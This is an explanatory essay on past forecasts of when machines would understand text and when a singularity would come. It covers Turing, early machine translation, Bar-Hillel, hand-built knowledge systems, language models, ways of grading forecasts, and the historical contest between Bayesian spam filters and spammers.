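# When would machines understand text, and when would the singularity come? The forecasts and what happened

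## What was being forecast, and how can such forecasts be graded?

Since 1950, scientists, novelists and heads of companies have predicted when two events in artificial intelligence (AI) would happen: the arrival of software that reliably understands written language, and the technological singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people make further change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Forecasters have reasoned from the speed of computer chips, surveys of researchers and long-run economic growth. A few expected the contest between spammers and spam filters to produce AI as a by-product. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened, provided that "understand" and "singularity" have fixed meanings.

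### Text understanding

Text understanding here means the ability to read ordinary writing and correctly answer questions about it, summarise it, translate it or act on it. This definition is based on behaviour because anyone can check an answer. Philosophers dispute whether a program that behaves this way also understands anything inwardly, and they have not agreed on an observation that would settle the matter.

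In a 1976 memo, *An Example for Natural Language Understanding and the AI Problems It Raises*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy chose a newspaper story as a target for reading programs. In the story, three robbers in a Brooklyn furniture store attacked a salesman, John Hug. Two pushed him down a freight elevator shaft, and the third tried to crush him with the car. Springs at the bottom stopped the car about twelve inches above him, and he lay pinned there for half an hour until his cries brought a porter.

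A program can find where Mr Hug lives by matching words, because one sentence of the story contains his address in Queens. Matching words is not enough to work out who "they" are in the clause "they were dissatisfied with the $1,200 they had forced him to give them". Grammatically, "they" could mean just the two men who did the pushing, but a reader takes it to mean all three robbers, knowing how robbers work together and what robbers want. No sentence in the story explains why Mr Hug shouted. McCarthy's answer is that he wanted someone to come and rescue him, which a reader can supply only by knowing that sound carries, that strangers often help and that people prefer to live. McCarthy also lists the questions of whether Mr Hug wanted to be crushed and what the robbers' names and addresses were. The right answer to the second is that the information is missing.

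McCarthy thought AI was not close to reading such stories. Twenty years later he added that the problems in the memo "haven't been solved or even substantially reformulated".

A program that can answer such questions sometimes may not answer them reliably. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) distinguish a program's capability frontier, the most advanced tasks it can do at all, from its reliability frontier, the most advanced tasks it does consistently without error. In one of their examples, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it got full of ink", and the program must say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models they tested in January 2025 got this wrong, at a time when leading models scored about 95% on school arithmetic problems. Standard tests had helped to hide such failures because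 the tests themselves contain mistakes, so developers could blame a model's last few errors on the test and move on to a harder one. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in up to 30% of the examples they checked from well-known reading-comprehension tests.

The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time can be large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested a program that operates a desktop computer using the 2025 model GPT-5. They ran it ten times on each task, and it solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. Vague instructions were part of the problem. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to specify what counted as success, the share that the program solved three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%.

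Repetition is also only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds robustness (whether the program still succeeds when the user rewords the request), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). Across 15 models released over 24 months, the paper found that accuracy had risen a good deal and reliability only a little. So a forecast that machines will "understand text" can come true in the weak sense years before it comes true in the strong sense.

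### The Turing test and the language model

Forecasters have used the Turing test, a test of conversation, more than any other. Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. In his game, an interrogator alone in a room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version run by Jones and Bergen (2025) in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a judge chats for five minutes on a split screen with one person and one program, then picks which is the person. The program passes unless judges pick it significantly less than half the time, the rate expected from blind guessing. Inattentive judges would also pick the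 program about half the time, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could catch a weak opponent. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that none of the studies reporting a pass followed Turing's instructions precisely. In their own stricter game, only one participant misidentified the program.

The programs that now take such tests are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write and converse. Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) explain how predicting words produces answers in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?* The model they tested, GPT-3, had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. At each step it computed the probability that each token would come next,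 added the most probable one to the text and repeated the process. The researchers typed in a passage, the letter Q, a question and the letter A. Because the training text contained many passages followed by questions and answers, the most likely continuation was often the correct answer. McCarthy had expected a reading program to need a parser, a store of general knowledge written as logic, and a separate problem solver. GPT-3 had none of these, yet its best variant answered up to 21 of McCarthy's 25 questions about Mr Hug correctly. But it was erratic. When told that shoe stores sell shoes and book stores sell books, it answered that a "downtown Brooklyn store" sells "Brooklyn".

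### Three meanings of the singularity

People linked reading to the singularity because they thought a machine could not read well without general intelligence, the ability to reason about almost anything. They also thought a machine with general intelligence would soon lead to machines that humans could not control or predict.

The classic argument for that further step comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided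 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also expected it to handle "ordinary language with great facility", so that its instructor could teach it quickly. Good also addressed the objection that a machine with merely human intelligence would be pointless because people are cheaper to produce. He replied that if anyone could build one, doubling the cost would probably buy ultraintelligence.

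The weak point is the word "explosion", because a machine could design better than people do without each generation adding much to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … never exceeds two. If the average is above 1, the sum keeps growing until physical constraints stop it. Good did not estimate this average, which is the main point on which believers and sceptics disagree.

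In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded" because we can no longer foresee what follows. He noticed the problem as a science fiction writer, when his colleagues increasingly found that careful extrapolation led to something they could not imagine. The argument is that predicting what a superior mind will do requires an equally good mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess: to know where the computer Deep Blue will move, a person must play at Deep Blue's level. The claim has a limit, though, since a much weaker player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Vinge allowed for routes besides AI, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.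 He also wrote that the singularity might never happen, because chips would stop improving if nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the outcome of a long run of exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals. In that outcome, people merge with their machines, and the combined intelligence far exceeds any before it. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong supports this view with the usual observation that the last 200 years brought more technological revolutions than the 20,000 years before them. That count depends on what qualifies as a revolution, and recent ones are easier to remember. The strong form of the view holds that technology follows smooth curves, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

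These three events need not happen in the same year. Good's begins when a machine takes over the design of its successors. If factories and slow experiments then delayed each new generation by a decade, people could still make sensible forecasts for some time, and Vinge's event would come later. Vinge's event could also come first, through biology, without any ultraintelligent machine. Kurzweil's requires people to join themselves to the technology, and Kurzweil expects human-level AI more than a decade before that. The strong versions contradict one another, as Yudkowsky points out. Someone who extends today's chip trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 predicts what Vinge considered unpredictable, and also assumes that Good's feedback loop won't change the trend's speed.

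### How to grade a forecast

A forecast needs an event, a date and a resolution criterion for other people to be able to grade it. The resolution criterion is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that determines whether the event has happened. Preferably, the forecast also includes a probability.

Turing came close to this standard. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The 70% is a limit on the interrogator's success rate, and Turing put no number on his confidence in the forecast. His bar is lower than the modern one, since a program clears it when judges take it for the person in at least 30% of games. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 with only minimal instructions won 36% of its games, which meets Turing's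 criterion but fell short of a robust pass under theirs.

Claims about the singularity are usually looser. A criterion is useful only if people who dislike the result would interpret it the same way as everyone else. In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), van Rooyen reported that two South African experts agreed on the test for such a claim but disagreed on whether it had been met.

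Forecasts then fall into four grades:

- **Met:** the event satisfied the criterion within the stated time.
- **Missed:** the time ran out first, or the event came before the stated range began.
- **Still open:** the event has not happened and the time has not run out.
- **Too vague to grade:** the forecast lacks a date, or nobody can say what observation would count against it.

A late event leaves the forecast missed, though an error of three years is obviously more forgivable than one of fifty.

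The wording of a forecast's date affects how the forecast can be graded. Suppose that in 1990 somebody predicts that a program will match the average sixteen-year-old on a national reading exam it has not seen, and words the date in one of three ways.

| Wording in 1990 | Program succeeds in 2003 | Program succeeds in 2023 | No success by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" | Met | Missed by three years | Missed |
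| "Between 2005 and 2030" | Missed, too early | Met | Still open |
| Median date 2015 | Before the median | After the median | After the median |

A forecast of "within thirty years" has a deadline of 2020 if it was made in 1990 and 2025 if it was made in 1995, so readers need to know its date. A forecaster who keeps repeating the phrase keeps moving the deadline and is never wrong. To avoid this "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge added to his own forecast of "within thirty years" that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. A range is useful because the forecast can be wrong in either direction, but a very wide range is easy to meet and deserves little credit.

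A median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A single outcome can't refute it, because the forecaster considered the event equally likely to come before or after that date. Medians can be graded only across many forecasts. If they are sound, about half of the events should come before their medians, and ten independent events would all come late only about once in a thousand times. Ten forecasts of the same event offer much weaker evidence, since one delay can make all ten late.

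Forecasts stated as probabilities can be graded more finely. The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to grade the confidence of AI agents, works for people too. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave the reading program an 80% chance by 2020 scores 0.64 if it succeeds only in 2023, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.09. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A median date alone amounts to a forecast of 50%, so it scores 0.25 whatever happens. To get a different score, the forecaster has to state something more, such as the year by which the event is 90% likely.

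## When did researchers from 1950 to 2000 expect machines to understand language?

### Turing's two forecasts

In 1950, Turing predicted that by about 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. He admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but he estimated how much work writing the program would take.

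Turing first estimated how much memory a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He preferred the lower figures, assumed that most of the capacity held visual impressions, and concluded that a machine could probably play the imitation game with 10⁹ digits (125 megabytes), half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer of the time held about 165,000 digits, but he thought 10⁷ was already practicable and that existing machines were probably fast enough. The remaining task was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 × 10⁹ digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000) if they threw nothing away.

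Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind, which he hoped would be mostly "blank sheets", and then educating it. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, and would also give instructions in some language through a separate channel. He had taught one simple machine a few things this way, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

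No program met Turing's criterion in 2000. GPT-4.5 met it in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, about 25 years later than he forecast. Turing was right that the machine would learn most of what it knew, but he underestimated the memory and computing speed it would need, at least for the method that worked. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they fill 2,800 times the memory that Turing allowed, and training them required vastly faster computers than his.

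Turing's forecast can be checked, whatever his purpose in making it, because he gave a date, a time limit and an error rate. He also wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Some historians still think it is a mistake to grade the forecast. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that Turing described four versions of the game, with different players, and never said how many interrogators to use. Turing followed the 70% figure with a second belief, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and Gonçalves reads the figure as a vivid way of describing that change in opinion. The second belief did not come true either. Anyone who said in 2000 that a machine was thinking could expect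 an argument, and the same is true in 2026.

Fifteen months after the paper appeared, Turing gave a much later date. Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952) discussed the test in a BBC radio broadcast, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* This time Turing described a jury whose members would each judge several times, sometimes questioning a real man. The machine would pass if it fooled "a considerable proportion" of the jury. The mathematician Max Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take "at least 100 years".

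In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot relies on this remark to call it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000. That goes too far, because Turing did publish a forecast in 1950, though for an easier event. A program could fool three interrogators in ten for five minutes and still fail under longer questioning. Even so, the two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because a machine that fools 30% of people surely stands *some* chance, and the 1950 game did not bar any questions either. Either Turing had become more cautious or he had a much longer examination in mind, but it is unclear from the transcript which.

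"At least 100 years" means 2052 or later. If the 2025 result counts as a match with no questions barred, Turing's first date was 25 years too early and his second at least 27 years too late. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon who also took part, was wary of all such dates. He recalled that people had been promising an artificial man within a few years, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50", ever since Descartes.

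### The translation demonstration of 1954

Translation attracted more money than conversation, and forecasters expected it much sooner. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The linguist Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had organised the project with IBM. In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be translating in "important functional areas of several languages". Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that IBM would design a computer specially for translation, which should be ready in three to five years. The Georgetown scholars expected to finish their part in the same time.

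The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), each dictionary entry had code numbers, and the rules specified what the computer should do when it met a particular code. The stem *ugl-*, for example, had two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and a code that sent the computer to the next entry. It printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule reversed the order of two words, turning *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".

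These rules worked because the team had chosen the sentences in advance. The computer checked only neighbouring entries, and no word had more than two translations. The sentences had no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and nearly every verb was in the third person. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes". The program could have handled more sentences of the same kind if the team had added words to the dictionary. Reporters preferred the general sentences, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for those. In a longer account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins found that the IBM release mentioned more than sixty sentences while the press of the time printed only twelve, and he suggests that the team may have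 cut the demonstration short.

Dostert extrapolated from the six rules, estimating that IBM's program might need as many as a hundred to translate scientific and technical writing in general. He expected each technical field to have its own dictionary at first, and everyday language to follow once linguists had more experience. But the team had fitted the rules to the sentences, so the rules' success did not show how many an unfamiliar sentence would need. Georgetown's researchers soon found this out. After receiving a government grant in 1956, they studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then, Hutchins reports, abandoned it and started four rival projects.

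The five years ended in January 1959. Dostert's forecast was somewhat vague, since he did not say which functional areas were important or how likely "may well be" was, but it had not come true by then on any reasonable reading. In 1970 the US Air Force began using Systran, a system with roots in the Georgetown work, for rough translations of Russian scientific texts. The demonstration did succeed in raising money, which Hutchins thinks was probably its more important aim.

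### "The box was in the pen"

On 15 February 1959, a month after Dostert's deadline, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel delivered a survey of the field, *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar Hillel, 1959), to the US Navy. He called it unreasonable to aim at fully automatic high-quality translation, by which he meant translation that was as good as an average qualified translator's work without human correction.

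In June 1952, Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time by the end of 1958, at a cost of about three million dollars a year. Many of them believed that a working system was close, but he thought they had solved the easy problems first and mistaken this for being nearly finished.

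His proof that the goal was out of reach, published as an appendix to that survey, rests on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argues as follows:

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Many languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose.
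2. Any competent reader chooses the enclosure at once, but neither the grammar nor the surrounding words determine the choice.
3. The reader relies on knowing how big things are. A toy box fits inside a playpen and does not fit inside a writing pen.
4. A computer does not have this knowledge, and no existing dictionary or program supplies it.
5. Adding this one fact would not help for long, because the next sentence would depend on a different one. The machine would need "a universal encyclopedia", which is "utterly chimerical".
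6. Such sentences may be rare, and a whole article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occur, a human editor has to check the output.

Bar-Hillel directed the second step of his argument at Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver had suggested that a reader who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could always work out its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who also use what they already know, and that Weaver had wrongly assumed it was true of computers.

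On the fifth step, Bar-Hillel anticipated the reply that engineers could simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People do not store all of these facts but infer them when needed. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences in the right circumstances.

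He also explained that his colleagues were so hopeful because settling the easy words in a sentence made the job look almost done. Suppose a Russian sentence has twenty words, and about thirteen of them have more than one possible English translation, giving tens of thousands of combinations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. But those four are the hard words, and they may take many times the effort of the first sixteen. Bar-Hillel estimated that existing methods would leave at least five or six ambiguous words in an average scientific sentence.

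Bar-Hillel's conclusion was stronger than his evidence. In the appendix he mostly writes of "the foreseeable future", but in the main survey he claims to have almost proved that the goal is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He was one of the few forecasters of the period to answer "never". Others in the field came to accept much of his critique. Oettinger (1963), who worked on translation at Harvard, agreed with its main outlines and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the inflated hopes.

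### The ALPAC report

The US Department of Defense, National Science Foundation and Central Intelligence Agency, which were funding this research, then wanted its results assessed. Their Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reported in 1966. It found that the United States had no shortage of human translators, and that machine translation, once people had corrected it, was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, quotes the committee's conclusion that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to a standard textbook he also quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

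The committee based one of its main arguments on an unfair comparison. It contrasted the clean English of the 1954 demonstration with the output of later Georgetown systems, which needed heavy editing, as though the research had gone backwards. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program was designed to show off prepared sentences, while the later systems had to translate texts that hadn't been chosen to suit them. The exaggerated demonstration had attracted research funding, and the committee's use of it as a benchmark later helped end that funding.

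ALPAC's forecast was more careful than Bar-Hillel's. "Immediate prospect" covers a few years, and the forecast was correct for good unedited translation over that period. The committee made no prediction about 1990 or 2020. It also recommended continued support for basic research on language and computers.

### Understanding built by hand

As translation research lost its funding, other researchers tried to give programs the knowledge they lacked, beginning with worlds small enough to describe completely. Terry Winograd wrote the best-known program of this kind, SHRDLU, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970, and described it in *Understanding Natural Language* (1972). SHRDLU conversed about a simulated table that held coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and it could move objects on the table with a simulated arm. The program analysed the grammar of a typed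 sentence, turned the meaning into a small procedure, and ran that procedure on its record of the table.

If a user told SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, the program had to decide which block "it" meant. It did this by combining grammar with a complete list of the objects and their sizes and positions. If the user mentioned "the pyramid" when the table held several, SHRDLU replied that it did not know which one the user meant. Within this world, SHRDLU had the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel said computers lacked.

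Winograd knew how much lay outside it. His book contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," in which "they" are the councilmen. If "feared violence" is replaced with "advocated revolution", "they" are the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. A program can make this choice only if it knows something about councils and protests, and people cannot write a complete description of politics as they can of a table.

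In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation, and he counted programs that handled "ordinary-language expressions" among the promising beginnings. Danny Hillis, quoted by Muehlhauser, recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he arrived as a new student in 1974, but that people there were much less hopeful when he joined it a few years later: "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." By 1986 Winograd was arguing, in a book with Fernando Flores, that computers could not understand language at all.

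Roger Schank of Yale tried to cover ordinary life with scripts, which he and Robert Abelson set out in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977). A script lists the usual steps of a familiar event. In the restaurant script, a customer enters, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If a story says that John orders a hamburger, pays and goes home, a program can match the sentences to the script and answer that John ate the hamburger, even though the story leaves this out.

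Scripts work as long as the story follows them. But somebody has to write one for every kind of event, the program has to recognise which one applies, and people mostly write about events because something unusual happened. For McCarthy's story of Mr Hug, a robbery script would include the threat, the money and the escape, but it would not help explain why a man pinned under an elevator shouts.

Douglas Lenat concluded that a machine would need the universal encyclopedia after all, and set out to build it. In 1984 he started the Cyc project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's plan for intelligent computers. His staff wrote common-sense statements in a logical language, one at a time, such as that people stay dead once they die and that a thing cannot be in two places at once. Lenat and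 Edward Feigenbaum explained the strategy in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first presented in 1987. They argued that people learn new things by connecting them to what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn almost nothing from a book. Once people had typed in enough knowledge, the program would be able to read, and reading would then add knowledge faster than typing.

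Lenat expected this changeover in the mid-1990s. His is the most specific forecast about machine reading from this period, with a mechanism, an approximate date and a result that outsiders could have checked. The forecast was wrong, as people were still entering the knowledge by hand in the mid-1990s and continued for decades. Cyc eventually contained tens of millions of statements and found some commercial uses, but reading never replaced its human authors. They put in well over a thousand person-years, compared with the three thousand that Turing's sixty programmers would have put in over fifty years. Turing had mentioned those programmers only to explain why he wanted a machine that learned.

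### Where Bar-Hillel's argument failed

SHRDLU, scripts and Cyc all support Bar-Hillel's third step. Their builders agreed that a reader needs knowledge of the world, and each program failed where it lacked that knowledge. Bar-Hillel was also right that counting neighbouring words cannot replace this knowledge. His examples, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen", contain the same words, so a program that ignores word order has to choose the same meaning of "pen" for both and will get one wrong.

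His point about the chairs shows that nobody can store everything people know in an encyclopedia. But as he says himself, people don't store it all either. They have finite brains and infer the rest, so the infinity of facts would not stop a finite machine that can also draw inferences. In 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for building such a machine, which is a reason to say "not soon" but does not support "altogether".

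He also assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge. Lenat made nearly the same assumption about the early stages, and it led to a circle, because a program needs knowledge to understand a sentence and needs to understand sentences to gain knowledge from them. Lenat hoped to break the circle by having people type in enough knowledge. Language models avoid it because they can start predicting the next word without any understanding. Training compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model slightly. Although hardly anyone writes that a toy box is larger than a writing pen, people do write about pens in pockets, toys in boxes, and lifting babies out of playpens, and a model that picks up these patterns will predict such sentences better than one that does not.

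Nobody had written rules for GPT-3 about elevators, robbers or cries for help, yet its answers about Mr Hug were mostly correct. Its answers showed that a program could learn a good deal of common sense in this way, which refutes the claim that no "imaginable program" could acquire the knowledge. Only a comparison of actual translations can establish whether machines translate as well as qualified people.

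Bar-Hillel's practical advice has held up better than his proof. Some colleagues wanted the computer to print the most frequent translation of any word it could not resolve, and to accept that perhaps 5% of sentences would be wrong. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because the translation would read smoothly, leaving the reader few clues about which sentences were wrong. He preferred a machine that showed an editor all the options. The programs that finally learned about the world from text did so by estimating which words were likely, and they too write fluently when they are wrong. In January 2025, most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested still misread the sentence about the pen used to stir coffee.

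## How did spam filters and spammers fight over words, and who was expected to win?

Bar-Hillel had shown that a program cannot tell what a sentence means by counting its words. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham found that counting words was still enough to separate spam, the unwanted email that advertisers and fraudsters send in bulk, from other email. Spam grew from about a tenth of all email in 1998 to more than half by the end of 2003. Graham's filter started a contest with spammers over vocabulary. Forecasters disagreed about who would win, and a few expected the contest to produce artificial intelligence.

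### A probability for every word

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes how he began by writing rules. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of his wanted mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more wanted messages. After six months, he gave up on rules and let a program find the telltale words itself.

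The program started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones, and counted how often each word appeared in each group. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), written four months later, Graham gives the example of "cash", which might appear in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 wanted messages. The two rates are 0.2 and 0.006, so the word's spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. The program also counted formatting codes and the headers, the technical lines that record where a message came from. "ff0000", the code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

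When a new message arrived, the program picked out the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from 0.5, in either direction, and combined them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

It treated the message as spam if P was above 0.9. The table applies the formula to a very short message, then to the same message with extra words.

| Word probabilities | Product of p | Product of (1 − p) | P |
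|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.1782 | 0.0008 | 99.6% |
| The same, plus three words at 0.05 | 0.0000223 | 0.000686 | 3.1% |
| The same, plus three words at 0.50 | 0.0223 | 0.0001 | 99.6% |

Writing the result as odds makes the reason easier to see. A word with spam probability p multiplies the odds of spam by p / (1 − p), so the first three words multiply them by 99, 9 and 1/4, which gives about 223 to 1. A word at 0.05 divides the odds by 19, so three of them divide the odds by 6,859. A word at 0.50 leaves the odds unchanged.

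The formula treats every word as independent evidence, which is why programmers call the method "naive". In Graham's mail, "sex" scored 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, and the formula combined them into a spam probability of 0.9997. That is too high, because a message with one of these words is more likely to contain the other. The error rarely mattered, since most messages scored close to 0 or 1 anyway.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked none of his wanted mail. Others had built similar filters in the 1990s, but these lost too many real messages. In *Spam*, the historian Brunton (2013) compares the 1.16% of wanted mail that one of them blocked with a later figure of 0.03% for Graham's. A stray spam takes about four seconds to delete, but a user who never sees a job offer can lose the job, so every filter has to let doubtful messages through. Spammers tried to write messages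 doubtful enough to be let through.

### Disguised words

A spammer can try to get past this formula by removing high-scoring words or adding low-scoring ones. The easiest way to remove a word is to misspell it. A filter has no record of "V1agra" at first, but once the user has marked a few such messages as spam, the new spelling counts more heavily against a message than the old one, because no friend or colleague writes it.

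In *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (*American Scientist*, 2007), Brian Hayes estimated that spammers could spell "Viagra" in at least a million readable ways. He found 113 of these spellings by reading about 10,000 of his own spam messages. When he then searched all 88,324 spams he had received in three years, the ordinary spellings were by far the most common. His filter sent almost all of the messages to the junk folder however they spelled the word.

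Other spammers disguised words from the filter while keeping them readable to the recipient. Emails can contain HTML, the code used for web pages, so a spammer could insert an invisible comment into the middle of "free". The recipient saw "free", while the filter received "fr" and "ee". Spammers could also replace letters with numeric codes that mail programs display as normal letters. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service, used these codes. Honest senders hardly ever write ordinary letters that way, so the codes were easy to detect, and by 2004 the figure had fallen to zero. Over the same period, the share of Hotmail's spam that broke up words with comments and other tags rose from 7% to 15%. This could be done in many ways, some of them hard to detect.

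Graham had not expected this trick to be a problem. His program deleted comments before it split the text into words, and fragments such as "ke" soon acquired high scores. But he was filtering one person's mail. Hotmail may have received more than a billion spams a day, too many for it to work out how each would look on a screen. According to USENIX's *2003 MIT Spam Conference* (2003), the lesson from one talk was that filters have to judge the "eye space", the text as the user sees it. A filter that did this fully might need to do much of what a web browser does.

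### Words borrowed from literature

Adding innocent words looked harder. Words such as "onion", which are as common in spam as in other mail, do not help the spammer, as the last row of the table shows. The filter also considered only fifteen words, and a typical spam had more than fifteen at 0.99, which left no room for neutral ones. The spammer needed words that were common in the recipient's own mail and rare in spam, and these differ from person to person. Graham wrote programs in Lisp, and no spam he had received mentioned the language, so "Lisp" worked almost like a password. One advertisement did get through because it happened to contain the programming words "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", and "morris", the name of a friend. Most people's filters would have treated all five as neutral.

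Spammers padded their messages with extra words anyway, at first choosing them at random from the dictionary. This worked badly because most dictionary words are rare, and a filter has no evidence either way about a word that has hardly ever appeared in the mail it was trained on, such as "chimera". Ordinary prose is better padding because it is full of words that people use in letters and advertisers do not. In Graham's mail, "though", "tonight" and "apparently" all indicated that a message was not spam. Thousands of out-of-copyright books were available online as plain text, so spammers wrote programs to chop them up and paste the pieces into messages. Brunton calls the result "litspam". He traced one sample of 45 words to four books, including Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World* and Sinclair Lewis's *Main Street*. The sample begins "Took her last look of the phantom in the glass", which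 comes from a fairy tale by George MacDonald.

Some of these messages got through. In December 2003, Malayter told users of the SpamBayes filter in *More "spam of the future" lately?* that messages made of nonsensical sentences and a link were getting spam scores of 10% or less, even though he had marked each one as spam. Graham argued that such disguises usually make spam easier to spot, because few people quote long passages of Dickens in real email.

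He was probably right about a carefully trained filter for one person. But many people shared a filter with their whole company, or with millions of other customers of the same email service, and a shared filter can only learn which words are innocent for most of its users. Spammers could also open their own Hotmail accounts and send test messages until one arrived. This mattered because, according to a review of several experiments that Hayes cites, padding is likely to work only if the spammer can find out which messages got through.

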